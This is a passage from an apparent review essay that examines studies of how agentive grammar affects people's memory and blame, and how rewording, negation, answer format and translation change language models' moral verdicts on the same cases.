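Boroditsky presented this research in a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article, and the newspaper's subheading promised "a different sense of blame in Japanese and Spanish". Liberman responded in a Language Log post, where he set the conclusions aside and went through the numbers from the English–Spanish experiment one by one.

Liberman first explained that the researchers had calibrated the test, because a memory experiment gives no information if everyone remembers everything or everyone guesses. They had chosen trivial events, similar-looking men and a very short delay. In pilot tests, people could only guess after a longer delay. Liberman considered such calibration normal practice, but it limits how far the result generalises. People who forget which of two similar men dropped some keys may still remember who drove into their car.

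The differences were also small. The Stanford students remembered the men in the accidents 1.9 points better than the men in the deliberate acts, while the Chileans remembered them 4.4 points worse and the bilingual students at Merced 7.1 points worse. Liberman accepted that these differences were statistically reliable but objected to Boroditsky's description of the consequences as "profound".

His most serious objection was that students at Stanford, the Universidad de Chile and Merced differ in much besides language. Stanford students might, for example, be more interested in who is liable for an accident. However, the groups performed similarly on deliberate acts, so a generally better memory at Stanford cannot explain the whole pattern. The result with Japanese speakers also supports the researchers, since it would be a coincidence if students in Santiago and Tokyo both cared less about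 liability. But the English speakers in both experiments were Stanford students, so anything unusual about them would affect both comparisons.

Half of the 38 bilinguals did the experiment in English and half in Spanish, which could have helped to separate the effect of language from that of background. They described accidents agentively 73.0% of the time in English and 63.2% in Spanish, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Fausey and Boroditsky therefore treated them as a single group, and Liberman inferred that the test language had made no significant difference to memory either.

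With only 19 people per language, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The ten-point difference in descriptions is more than half the gap between Stanford and Chile. Liberman noted that even a clear difference between the two halves would have been ambiguous, because speaking Spanish can bring to mind the attitudes of a Spanish-speaking family as well as Spanish grammar.

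The bilinguals' scores raise a further problem for the argument that habits of description drive memory. The Chilean group described accidents least agentively, at 62.5% compared with about 68% for the bilinguals, so by that argument it should have had the most trouble remembering who was involved. Yet the bilinguals had the lower memory score for accidents and the larger drop from deliberate acts to accidents. The difference between the groups may well be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that memory follows description closely.

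Liberman also noted that hearing 24 priming sentences had about twice the effect on memory of being a Spanish-speaking student in Chile rather than an English-speaking one at Stanford. Stanford students who heard no sentences averaged 81.4%, more than either primed group, so the non-agentive sentences seem to have impaired memory rather than the agentive ones improving it. He concluded that language nudges thought in certain circumstances, but that the experiment did not establish a different sense of blame in Spanish. The participants did not judge blame, and Boroditsky's evidence on blame came from English speakers reading about the Super Bowl.

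### Results that point the other way

Filipović found that Spanish speakers remembered whether an event had been accidental or deliberate much better than English speakers did. This counts against the idea that Spanish makes its speakers less attentive to accidents, which would predict worse memory for accidents in general. She showed ten short videos of deliberate and accidental events to 20 English speakers in England, 20 Spanish speakers in Zaragoza and 20 people who had grown up in the United States speaking both languages. Participants described each video, spent two minutes counting letters, and then answered questions about what they had seen, including whether each event had been accidental or deliberate.

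The English and Spanish speakers recalled about equally well that a deliberate act was deliberate. For accidents, the English speakers' mean error score was 49.55, about four times the Spanish speakers' 12.45. Filipović describes these scores both as percentages and as statistically transformed values, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The bilinguals did about as well as the Spanish speakers, whichever language they had used for their descriptions.

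Filipović's explanation is that Spanish speakers, unlike English speakers, have to decide whether an event was deliberate before they can choose a verb form, so they remember whether it was. Bilinguals keep the distinction in English by adding phrases like "by accident", so their memory is no worse when they speak English.

Filipović's participants described the videos first, however, so they may have been remembering their own sentences. An English speaker who recalls saying "she knocked the bottle off the desk" has to guess whether it was deliberate, while a Spanish speaker who recalls saying *se le cayó la botella* (the bottle fell on her) can tell from the verb that it was not. Each person also saw only about five accidents, and Filipović counted unanswered questions as errors.

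Filipović's finding is compatible with Fausey and Boroditsky's, since she tested memory for whether the person meant to act and they tested memory for who acted. English speakers may remember the person better, and Spanish speakers the intent. On the path model of blame, an observer needs both, and remembering that a guest broke the vase by accident should matter a good deal to how much anyone blames her. Filipović's finding would therefore lead to milder blame in Spanish because speakers remember more about the accident, rather than less, as Fausey argues.

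Japanese speakers did not show a general weakness in remembering doers either. Qu and Miwa (2025), in *Conceptualisation of event roles in L1 and L2 by Japanese learners*, showed Japanese and English speakers 200 pairs of line drawings, one drawing after the other, and asked whether the two were the same. The drawings showed people chasing animals, animals chasing people, people throwing objects and disasters threatening people. Some pairs differed in the doer, and others in the person or thing acted on.

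Qu and Miwa expected English speakers to be better at noticing a changed animal or disaster, because English speakers more readily make such things the subject of a sentence. But Japanese speakers were just as accurate at this, and more accurate at noticing a different human victim. They were also better at noticing a different person chasing an animal, which Qu and Miwa had not predicted. They suggest that Japanese speakers tend to take the viewpoint of the human in a scene, whether that person is chasing or running away.

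Recruitment could explain part of this. Qu and Miwa recruited the English speakers through an online platform and admit that some may not have taken the task seriously. After they removed people who scored close to chance, 49 of the 61 English speakers and all 48 Japanese speakers remained.

A comparison among the Japanese participants avoids that problem. Those who rated their own English more highly were better at noticing when an animal chaser had changed and worse at noticing when a human victim had changed, which made them more like the English speakers. Learning English might have shifted their attention, though people who become good at English may differ from others in ways besides grammar. Scores on a vocabulary test, a more objective measure of proficiency, did not show the same shift for both kinds of change.

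None of the drawings showed an accident. The results therefore count against the broad idea that English speakers pay more attention to doers, but not against the narrower claim about accidents, which does not predict a difference for deliberate acts.

Evidence from Basque and Spanish speakers is similarly mixed. In the experiments of *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension*, speakers of both languages reacted faster and more accurately to the doer of an event than to the person or thing affected. Basque speakers were better than Spanish speakers at recognising doers and worse at recognising those affected. But when describing the events, Basque speakers were no more specific than Spanish speakers about the doers, and were more specific about those affected. *Between Two Grammatical Gender Systems* reviews the wider research on language and recall, and lists five studies that found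 effects of language and four that did not.

### Comparing judgments of responsibility

When the memory studies appeared, the researchers said it was an open question whether English speakers blame people for accidents more than Spanish or Japanese speakers do. The Croatian replication of the restaurant-fire experiment compared how strongly one change of wording affected blame in two languages. It did not test whether speakers who usually leave out the doer are more lenient.

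As part of the Causality Across Languages project, Evers, Bellingham and colleagues showed 24 videos to 20 Spanish speakers in Spain, 16 Mandarin speakers in Beijing and 12 Yucatec Maya speakers in a Mexican village (*The role of intentionality in causal attribution is culturally mediated*, 2017). In each video, one person sets off a chain of events that involves a second person. For example, someone walks into a room and sneezes loudly, and a startled person tears a sheet of paper. In another version, the first person deliberately pushes the second, who tears the paper. Participants divided ten tokens between the two people and a "neither" pile, according to how responsible each person was for the outcome.

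Spanish speakers gave about 3.6 fewer tokens, adjusted for other features of the videos, to a person who started the chain involuntarily, by sneezing or losing their balance. Mandarin speakers made no reliable reduction. The Maya speakers gave 2.2 fewer tokens, a difference that missed the strict threshold the researchers had set. When someone acted on purpose, such as by singing badly and driving a listener out of the room, it made no significant difference in any group whether they had also intended the result.

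Evers and colleagues had predicted the contrast from earlier research in social psychology, which suggests that people in China pay more attention to groups and circumstances, and people in Western countries more to an individual's intentions. They did not attribute the contrast to grammar, and they left the question of whether the groups also describe such events differently to later work. The samples were small and differed in other ways. For instance, all the Mandarin speakers were students at a school of foreign languages, while the Maya speakers were 44 years old on average.

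The word "responsibility" is another difficulty, because the experimenters tried to keep participants from thinking in terms of blame. They told participants to imagine explaining the events to someone who wanted to know what had happened and why. An answer to that question describes causal involvement more than blame.

Bohnemeyer reports results from a larger round of the same task, with 20 people per group. Japanese, Spanish and Yucatec Maya speakers assigned significantly more responsibility to people who acted intentionally. Speakers of Mandarin, Basque and four other languages from Russia, Uganda, Ethiopia and China did not. These results do not establish that grammar explains the difference. Spanish and Japanese speakers often describe accidents non-agentively, but the results include no English speakers, so they cannot show whether either group is more lenient about accidents than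 English speakers are. Basque speakers also distinguish intended from accidental events when they describe them, but intent did not reliably change their ratings.

*Typological encoding of agency constraints causal event cognition* examines that last contrast. In the study, 32 Spanish speakers and 22 Basque speakers rated responsibility for events in the project's videos. The Spanish speakers' ratings depended mainly on whether the person had acted intentionally, while the Basque speakers' ratings depended more on how involved the person had been. In Basque, the subject of a transitive verb takes a special ending, so "she" in "she broke the vase" has a different form from "she" in "she fell". The researchers suggest that regularly marking the doer in this way makes involvement more important to Basque speakers.

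If so, the mechanism differs from the one in Fausey's argument. The two groups described accidents and deliberate acts in similar ways, so their usual descriptions cannot explain why they rated responsibility differently. The grammatical ending is one possible explanation, but a comparison of two communities cannot rule out others. The published statistics also need checking. With groups of 32 and 22, the reported test statistic would give a p-value below 0.00001, not the reported 0.01. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or the analysis used different numbers.

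Another way to separate language from culture is to keep the language the same and vary the culture. Ariño Bizarro and Ibarretxe Antuñano (2024), in *Language influences how Spanish speakers from different cultural backgrounds think*, did this with 202 Spanish speakers from Spain and Latin America. Both groups judged and described causal events according to how intentional the events were. The researchers conclude that language is a determining factor in how people attribute responsibility.

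The result is consistent with Spanish grammar shaping the judgments. But the study did not compare Spanish with any other language, and Japanese and Maya speakers also gave weight to intent. People in Spain and Latin America could agree because they share a language, because they share other things, or because most people in many places think intent matters.

### Bilinguals recalling their own accidents

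Comparisons between communities always leave room for explanations like these, because experimenters cannot randomly assign people to grow up in one community or another. They can, however, randomly assign bilinguals to use one of their languages. Toskos Dils (2025) did this in *Language Shapes Blame and Victimhood in Bilinguals' Autobiographical Memory*, with people equally comfortable in Spanish and English. Each participant wrote in their assigned language about two accidents from their own life, one from childhood and one from adulthood. They then rated how much they were to blame for each accident and how much they were its victim.

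Participants who wrote in English recalled causing an accident about as often as being the victim of one. Those who wrote in Spanish more often recalled being the victim. Because participants were assigned a language at random, differences between schools or families are unlikely to explain the result. The strength of the effect is hard to judge because the publication is a one-paragraph conference abstract with no sample size or test statistics.

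The result also concerns which accidents people remembered, rather than how they judged a given accident. Someone writing in English might remember dropping a neighbour's phone, while the same person writing in Spanish might remember being knocked off a bicycle, and they could assign blame accurately in both cases. Many bilinguals use one language at home and the other at school or work, and memories tend to come back more easily in the language of the original event. If most of these participants spoke Spanish in early childhood, writing in Spanish could have led them to remember accidents from an age when other people were usually responsible for what happened to them. The grammar of *se me cayó* ("it fell on me"), which presents the speaker as affected, could produce the same result.

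A follow-up could separate these possibilities by having everyone judge the same event. Researchers could have people cause a minor accident in the laboratory, such as knocking over a rigged stack of cups, and then ask them about it in one language or the other.

This is the closest human parallel to asking an AI system about its own mistake in different languages, because the language of the question changes while the person or system answering stays the same. As with people, mentioning an error is separate from accepting blame for it. A model might mention fewer of its errors when a user writes in Spanish, or it might mention the same errors in both languages but accept less blame for them in Spanish.

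### Judging in a foreign language

People judge some moral dilemmas differently in a language they learned later in life. This foreign-language effect complicates bilingual experiments because it can change people's judgments regardless of how each language describes accidents. Albert Costa and colleagues reported the effect in 2014, using a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In their main experiment, 18% of participants who read the dilemma in their native language said they would push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. When saving the five required only throwing a switch, about 80% said they would do it in either language.

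Native Spanish speakers were more willing to push the man when reading in English, and native English speakers were more willing when reading in Spanish. The effect therefore depended on whether the language was foreign to the reader. If Spanish or English grammar were responsible, the same language should have increased willingness in both groups.

Researchers have suggested that a foreign language may arouse less emotion because people usually learn it in classrooms rather than from parents and friends, so the thought of pushing someone to his death may be less upsetting. People may also think more slowly and carefully in a foreign language, or be slower to recall the rules they learned as children. Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, still found an effect, but on average it was much smaller than in Costa's main experiment. The effect appears mostly in dilemmas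 like the footbridge, where someone has to harm another person directly. Like other trolley problems, these dilemmas measure what people choose, not how they assign blame.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a foreign language may be one with little training text. A model has no childhood, so the explanations based on childhood emotion do not apply to it. If its verdicts change in a language with little training text, that may be because it understands the case less well.

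In experiments on people, an effect of using a foreign language can be mistaken for an effect of grammar. If native Spanish speakers blame a clumsy guest more when they read about her in English, the cause might be English grammar or the fact that English is their second language. An experimenter can test this by adding native English speakers who learned Spanish later. If grammar is responsible, they should also blame her more in English, whereas an effect of using a foreign language would make them blame her more in Spanish.

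## Whether wording within one language changes a model's verdict

Someone who has read that Mrs. Smith toppled the candle will still remember it when reading that the candle toppled, so experiments on people mostly give each version to a different group. A language model starts each conversation without a record of earlier ones, unless a developer supplies one, so researchers can show the same model both versions many times. Several teams have recently done this with other changes of wording, but no published study appears to have compared "she broke the vase" with "the vase broke".

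### What models weigh

Agentive wording should matter most to a judge who bases blame on who did what, and less to one who looks for intent, effort or duty.

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, tested which factors affect models' judgments of blame and credit, using an invented game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each prompt stated each contestant's strength, effort and force (strength times effort), the weight of the box and whether they lifted it. The model then rated from 0 to 10 how much each contestant was to blame for a failure or deserved credit for a success. In all 55 scenarios, the two contestants had the same strength, effort or force, which helps show which of the three the model relies on.

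Suppose a weak contestant and a strong one each use half their strength and fail to lift the box. In the team's earlier experiments, people blamed them about equally. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 blamed the weaker one more, because that person had produced less force. If the weak contestant strains and the strong one barely tries, they can produce the same force. In that case, people blamed the strong contestant more, while the models blamed both about equally.

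Xiang and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of seven simple formulas. A formula that used only force best fitted the models' ratings, with correlations of 0.71 for GPT-4's blame ratings and 0.82 for its credit ratings. The formula that best fitted people's ratings combined how hard the contestants had tried with whether a different effort could have changed the result (0.92 and 0.90). The models' ratings also correlated much more strongly with people's for credit after successes than for blame after failures. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.46 for GPT-4, and 0.79 and 0.20 for GPT-4o.

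The team then tested ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, all from 2024 or earlier. *Actual or counterfactual?* reports that larger models' blame ratings were closer to people's, but force was still the best predictor of most models' ratings.

A model that judges this way might respond strongly to a sentence that names who did it. However, every prompt gave the force as a number, and the models may have relied on that number because it was the figure most directly tied to the outcome. An account of a restaurant fire has no such figure.

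Yu and colleagues used stories closer to real disputes, in English and Chinese. The best of the 32 models they tested, Grok-4.3, chose the same level of responsibility or blame as the human experts 58% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible answers.

They also studied five small open models, with between one and eight billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from each model's internal activity, whether a character acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could prevent it and had a duty to prevent it. In the three larger models, the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time about intention and duty, compared with 50% for guessing.

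A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so Yu and colleagues also altered each model's internal activity along the direction associated with each fact. In all five models, strengthening the signal for intention or duty tended to raise the responsibility and blame they assigned, and weakening it tended to lower them. The effect was most consistent 40% to 80% of the way through the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Results for freedom, foresight and control varied more between models.

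These experiments suggest that a Spanish verb form that hints at intent could affect a model's judgment, because the model does use intent. Agentive wording in English would have to affect the judgment either through causation, which was not among the five facts, or by leading the model to guess what the person meant to do.

The identity of the person in a story can also affect a model's explanation. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave three open models short reports of success or failure, such as a student failing a programming class, and varied the person's name, gender, nationality, race and religion. The models chose effort, ability, task difficulty or luck as the explanation. The researchers measured a model's leaning towards effort and ability by adding the probabilities it gave to those two and subtracting the probabilities it gave to difficulty and luck.

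Aya-Expanse-8B tended to choose difficulty and luck as causes, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B tended to choose effort and ability. The choices also varied with the person's identity, for example between men and women of the same nationality. They concern causes more than blame, since a student who fails for lack of ability may have done nothing wrong. But because they varied with identity, a test of grammar should use the same names in both versions of a story.

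### Rewriting 2,939 everyday conflicts

The largest test of wording is by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, dated January to March 2025, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Four other models then chose among the subreddit's five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information. This produced 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts.

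In three superficial edits, Gemini removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant remark, for instance about the weather. Two edits changed the point of view. The other six added a sentence that might sway a reader, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

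Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when one condition changes. They compared the model's verdict on each edited post with its most common verdict over three runs on the original. In a separate test, they took 100 unedited posts and changed only the instructions.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
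|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs did not all agree) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Superficial details | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
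| No instructions, only the post | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that superficial edits changed verdicts about as often as asking again would. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the rate for asking again comes from three runs, which have three chances to disagree, whereas each edited post got only one run. A rough calculation suggests that one more run on the original post would have changed between 3% and 6% of verdicts, so the superficial edits may have had a small effect beyond that. The evidence for such an effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, which was otherwise the most consistent of the four models.

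The figure for point of view is much larger, but it combines several changes. The original posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" edit mostly removed references to Reddit and changed the closing question. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This edit alone flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, which called the narrator "the main person".

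The researchers also changed the instructions, so the model chose among labels such as "You're the Asshole" for the original posts and "At_Fault" for the rewritten ones. These are different judgments, since a guest who knocks over a vase may be at fault for the damage without being an asshole. Much of the 24.3% could therefore reflect the change in labels, and only the six-point gap between the two versions offers any direct evidence about point of view.

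The effects of the added sentences were easier to interpret. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The share also rose, by 1.9 points, when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong.

In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. After Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

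Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-justification as suspicious. A reader who asks why a speaker chose certain words might do the same. Alternatively, forum users may be harsher to defensive posters, and the models could have learned that association from their verdicts. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Not every flip is a mistake, either. Another added sentence, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", gives the judge new information about the narrator. Agentive wording also carries extra information, so a model that blamed the guest a little more after "she broke the vase" would not necessarily be unreliable.

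Among the edited posts, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator carried any blame at all. Verdicts that no one was at fault were the least stable, and verdicts against the other party were the most stable. Their published flip rates are 54.0% and 8.9%, but the rates for the separate verdicts are too high to be consistent with the overall flip rate of 12.4%, so the ordering is more reliable than the numbers. If the ordering holds for accidents, wording would matter most where a model is inclined to say that nobody was to blame.

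None of the 11 edits changes agentive grammar alone. The third-person rewrite comes closest, because Gemini was told to describe events neutrally and may have replaced some agentive sentences. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly change how much agency or intent a story implies, but they did not measure how often this happened.

### Negation and the form of the answer

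Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, changed the grammar more precisely, though they changed negation and conditionals rather than agency. They gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas, each with a proposal to accept or reject. In one, a repairman could rob a business to pay for surgery that might save his daughter from a permanent disability. The model read one of four proposals:

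- The repairman should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if that means robbing the store.
- He should not save his daughter if that means robbing the store.

Elkins and Chun counted a model as supporting the robbery if it agreed with a proposal to commit it or disagreed with a proposal not to. They asked for each decision 30 times and calculated how often the model supported the robbery under each wording. Their index is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest, so 0 means the wording made no difference and 1 means it completely reversed the decision.

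The average was 0.52. Some of that is noise, because the highest and lowest of four small samples will usually differ. By a rough calculation, a model that flipped a coin every time would score about 0.19. Small open models averaged 0.81, while American and Chinese commercial models each averaged 0.36. The commercial models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Part of the inconsistency may be legitimate. The index counts it as a reversal when someone disagrees both that the repairman should rob the store and that he should not. Someone who thinks the robbery would be excusable but not required can consistently give both answers.

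For the small open models, Elkins and Chun suggest a more basic failure: they react to "rob the store" and ignore the "not". A tendency to answer "disagree" whatever the proposal would also explain at least some of the pattern in their figures. Averaged over all the dilemmas, these models disagreed with 71% of the plain positive proposals and 80% of the plain negative ones. In the longer forms, they disagreed with 54% of the positive proposals and 97% of the negative ones. If they had just missed the "not", the last two figures should have been close together.

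In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed an experiment to separate such tendencies from moral judgment. When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it may approve of the act, favour the word "yes" or favour whichever option comes first. Huang asked about both approval and opposition, reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and in further tests replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B. The 1.35 million trials covered 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run in 23 configurations, some with written-out reasoning and some without.

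A consistent judge who answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?". Huang scored departures from this on a scale from −1 to +1, where a negative score means too many "no" answers and a positive score too many "yes" answers. The largest apparent bias was −0.91, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored when "yes" was printed first and it answered without reasoning beforehand.

To find the source, Huang compared this score with the score when "no" came first. Half their sum measures the effect of the answer words, which stays the same when the order changes, and half their difference measures the effect of position, which reverses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the words accounted for −0.70 and position for −0.21. In the tests with A and B, the model had no reliable preference for affirming over denying. Its apparently unstable moral view came almost entirely from a bias towards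 "no" and towards the last option.

This does not hold for every model. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning effort set to none, looked nearly unbiased in the yes-or-no test (−0.08), but it strongly preferred the affirmative verdict in the tests with neutral labels (+0.42). It tended to pick "approve" when the question was about approval and "oppose" when it was about opposition, even though the answer was only a letter. Swapping labels and positions does not remove this preference, because the preference depends on the meaning of the question. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar but weaker preference.

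Reasoning before the answer reduced some of these biases. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero and lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest reasoning effort Huang tested. Reasoning made less difference in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same AITA verdict under all three structured sets of instructions for 69.2% of posts with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it.

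If the question and the possible answers stay the same, a constant bias towards one answer cannot by itself explain why a model blames Mrs. Smith more after one account than after the other. But it can hide a real effect of wording if the model answers "no" both times. Huang also found that these biases were strongest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, which is where changing a verb would be most likely to change the verdict.

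The two other experiments are more vulnerable to this problem. Elkins and Chun's negative proposals reverse which answer counts as support for the act, so a tendency to answer "disagree" looks like sensitivity to grammar. Their prompt also always listed "agree" before "disagree". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the answer labels along with the point of view, so the largest effect they found from rewriting could partly reflect the form of the answer.

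Free-text responses avoid limiting models to a fixed set of options, but the prompt has to ask for a decision. Huang had models say in their own words what they would do, then had two models from different families classify each response. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses, and they agreed on more than 99% of the responses they both scored.

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva submitted posts without adding a question, models often gave support and advice instead of a verdict. In this setup, 9.2% of responses blamed the narrator alone, compared with 38.2% under the usual instructions. The model that sorted these responses into five verdicts matched each of two human raters only about half the time, so some of the 55% flip rate is probably misclassification. It was much more reliable at judging whether a response blamed the narrator at all.

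### The missing test of agentive wording

A researcher could easily test the effect of wording directly by giving a model each account of the restaurant fire in a separate conversation and asking it to rate blame as the Stanford students did. No published work appears to have done this, or to have tested a language model on a set of matched transitive and intransitive sentences. Elkins and Chun list the passive voice among the changes that still need testing.

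*Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) describes work on predicting, from the text of a crime report, how guilty readers will think a suspect is. It cites the restaurant-fire research as a reason to expect small changes of wording to matter. But predicting readers' ratings is a different task from giving a verdict. A system could predict accurately that readers will blame Mrs. Smith more after "she toppled the candle" and still give the same verdict itself whichever account it read.

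*The blame game* (2023) reports that readers of social media posts blamed the author less when the post presented the author as suffering harm, and more when its language gave the author agency and power. A model trained on such posts and their replies could learn the same association. As with the Old Bailey records, though, the wording may partly reflect what happened.

Existing tests show that presentation can change a model's moral verdict when the events stay the same, and they give a rough idea of how often irrelevant edits do so. They can't be used to estimate the effect of agentive wording, because a model could disregard a sentence about the weather and still respond to the difference between "she toppled the candle" and "the candle toppled". Similarly, a model that misinterprets "not" may handle transitive verbs correctly. Flip rates also don't show the direction of the change, whereas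 agentive wording is predicted to raise blame for the person named.

In the original experiment, agentive wording raised blame by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. A flip rate could miss a change of that size altogether, because every verdict could stay at "the narrator is at fault". A numerical rating would show it, and Huang found that ratings were also much more consistent than yes-or-no answers when the form of the question changed.

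Studies should report results in points on the scale as well as in Cohen's *d*. Some models give almost the same answer every time, so a trivial difference could produce a very large *d*. The effect would then look far larger than the human one, even though it would matter no more to someone asking for a verdict.

Such a test would also need rewordings that don't change who is described as acting, such as "she knocked over the candle" in place of "she toppled the candle". If those changed the rating as much as "the candle toppled" did, the model would be sensitive to wording in general. An agentless passive, such as "the candle was toppled", would be a useful third version. Every version should end by stating that Mrs. Smith's napkin started the fire and that she had not meant it to.

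Tests should use new stories. The restaurant fire story was published in 2010, and models' training text probably includes descriptions of the experiment and its results. A model might therefore reproduce the published finding even if the same change of verb had no effect on its verdict about an unfamiliar accident.

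## Whether translating a case changes a model's verdict

Translating a case replaces every word, while rewording it in English changes a few verbs or a closing question. Researchers usually translate the instructions too. If the verdict changes, the cause could be the grammar of the new version, the moral views common in texts in that language, or the model's lower proficiency in it. Most published comparisons cannot separate these causes.

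### Six languages and three sources of reference answers

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest comparisons, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on moral questions. The models came from five families (Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) and had between 2 and 70 billion parameters. They received both the cases and the instructions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian or Spanish, and had to reason step by step before answering.

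A test of this kind needs reference answers, which depend on who supplies them. Farid and colleagues therefore used four collections of cases judged by different groups of people. English speakers had judged the cases in MoralExceptQA, which has 148 stories about breaking a rule, and in the much larger ETHICS. Chinese annotators had judged those in CMoralEval. The team machine-translated these three collections into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because speakers of each of the six languages had judged cases in their own language.

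A model that disagrees with English speakers when prompted in Hindi might be giving the answers that Hindi speakers would give. UniMoral can test this because it includes Hindi speakers' judgments, but the models generally did not agree well with them. The table shows agreement with native speakers' judgments, averaged over the 13 models, and the lowest and highest scores among individual models.

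| Language | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

### Weaker ability or different values

The scores in the table are weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. Suppose that people judged 60 of 100 acts permissible, and that a model calls 50 acts permissible and is right about 40 of them. Its precision for "permissible" is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Its recall is 40 out of 60, or 0.67, because it missed 20 acts that people had judged permissible. F1 combines the two:

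F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This calculation gives 0.73 for "permissible" and 0.67 for "not permissible". The overall score is 0.70, the average of the two weighted by the number of cases with each reference answer (60 and 40). A model that called all 100 acts permissible would score only 0.45 overall, because its score for "not permissible" would be 0.

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a test with two possible answers. The averages for Arabic and Hindi are below that, which is hard to explain by a difference in values, because a model that had picked up the moral views of Hindi texts should agree with Hindi speakers more often than chance.

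Some of the lowest scores seem to come from models failing at the task. Two models scored 0.13 in Hindi and two scored 0.13 in Arabic. By a rough calculation, a model would get that score if it gave the same answer to every case and that answer was right 29% of the time. Answers that the scoring program could not read might also lower a score. In one published example, a model gave a usable verdict in five languages but nothing readable in Hindi.

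Other models did well on the same Hindi cases. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 in Hindi and 0.77 in English, while Gemma4-26B, a newer model with about three times as many parameters, scored 0.13 in Hindi. The low Hindi average therefore seems to reflect how particular models handle Hindi more than Hindi speakers' morality. All 13 models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may have smaller gaps between languages.

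Farid and colleagues argue that neither translation nor the origin of the reference answers can explain the advantage of English. The UniMoral results support them on translation, but different people judged the cases in each language. If the Hindi speakers disagreed more among themselves, their majority view would be harder for any model to match.

The Chinese collection provides weaker support. Farid and colleagues note that the models did no better in Chinese than in English on cases that Chinese annotators had judged. But the averages for English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish are all between about 0.46 and 0.52, which is close to chance. If the models could barely do the task in any language, small differences between languages are weak evidence of whose morality they follow.

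A French test gives cleaner evidence that a model can match the same moral norms less well in one language than in another. In *HistoiresMorales*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) translated 12,000 short English stories into French, each with a moral and an immoral action. They adapted details to French life, such as changing a one-dollar tip to a one-euro tip, and had native speakers check samples. Four French annotators reviewed 500 of the norms behind the stories and accepted 98% as fitting French values. The models still matched the norms better in English. Differences between French and American morality are unlikely to explain that gap, but smaller amounts of French training text might.

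A researcher could separate ability from values by first asking factual questions about each case, such as who did what and whether they meant to, and comparing moral verdicts only where the model answers correctly in both languages. Repeating each question would also help, because a difference in values should push the verdict in the same direction each time, while poor understanding should produce more scattered or unreadable answers. Repetition is not enough alone, because a model that gives the same verdict whatever the case would also look consistent.

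### How often verdicts differ, and what the models give as reasons

For each pair of languages, Farid and colleagues calculated the flip rate, which is how often a model's verdict on the same case differs between the two languages. Average scores do not show this. On the cases that English speakers had judged, verdicts differed between English and Spanish 18% of the time, between English and Russian 20%, and between English and Chinese 21%. On the Chinese cases, Chinese and English verdicts differed 18% of the time.

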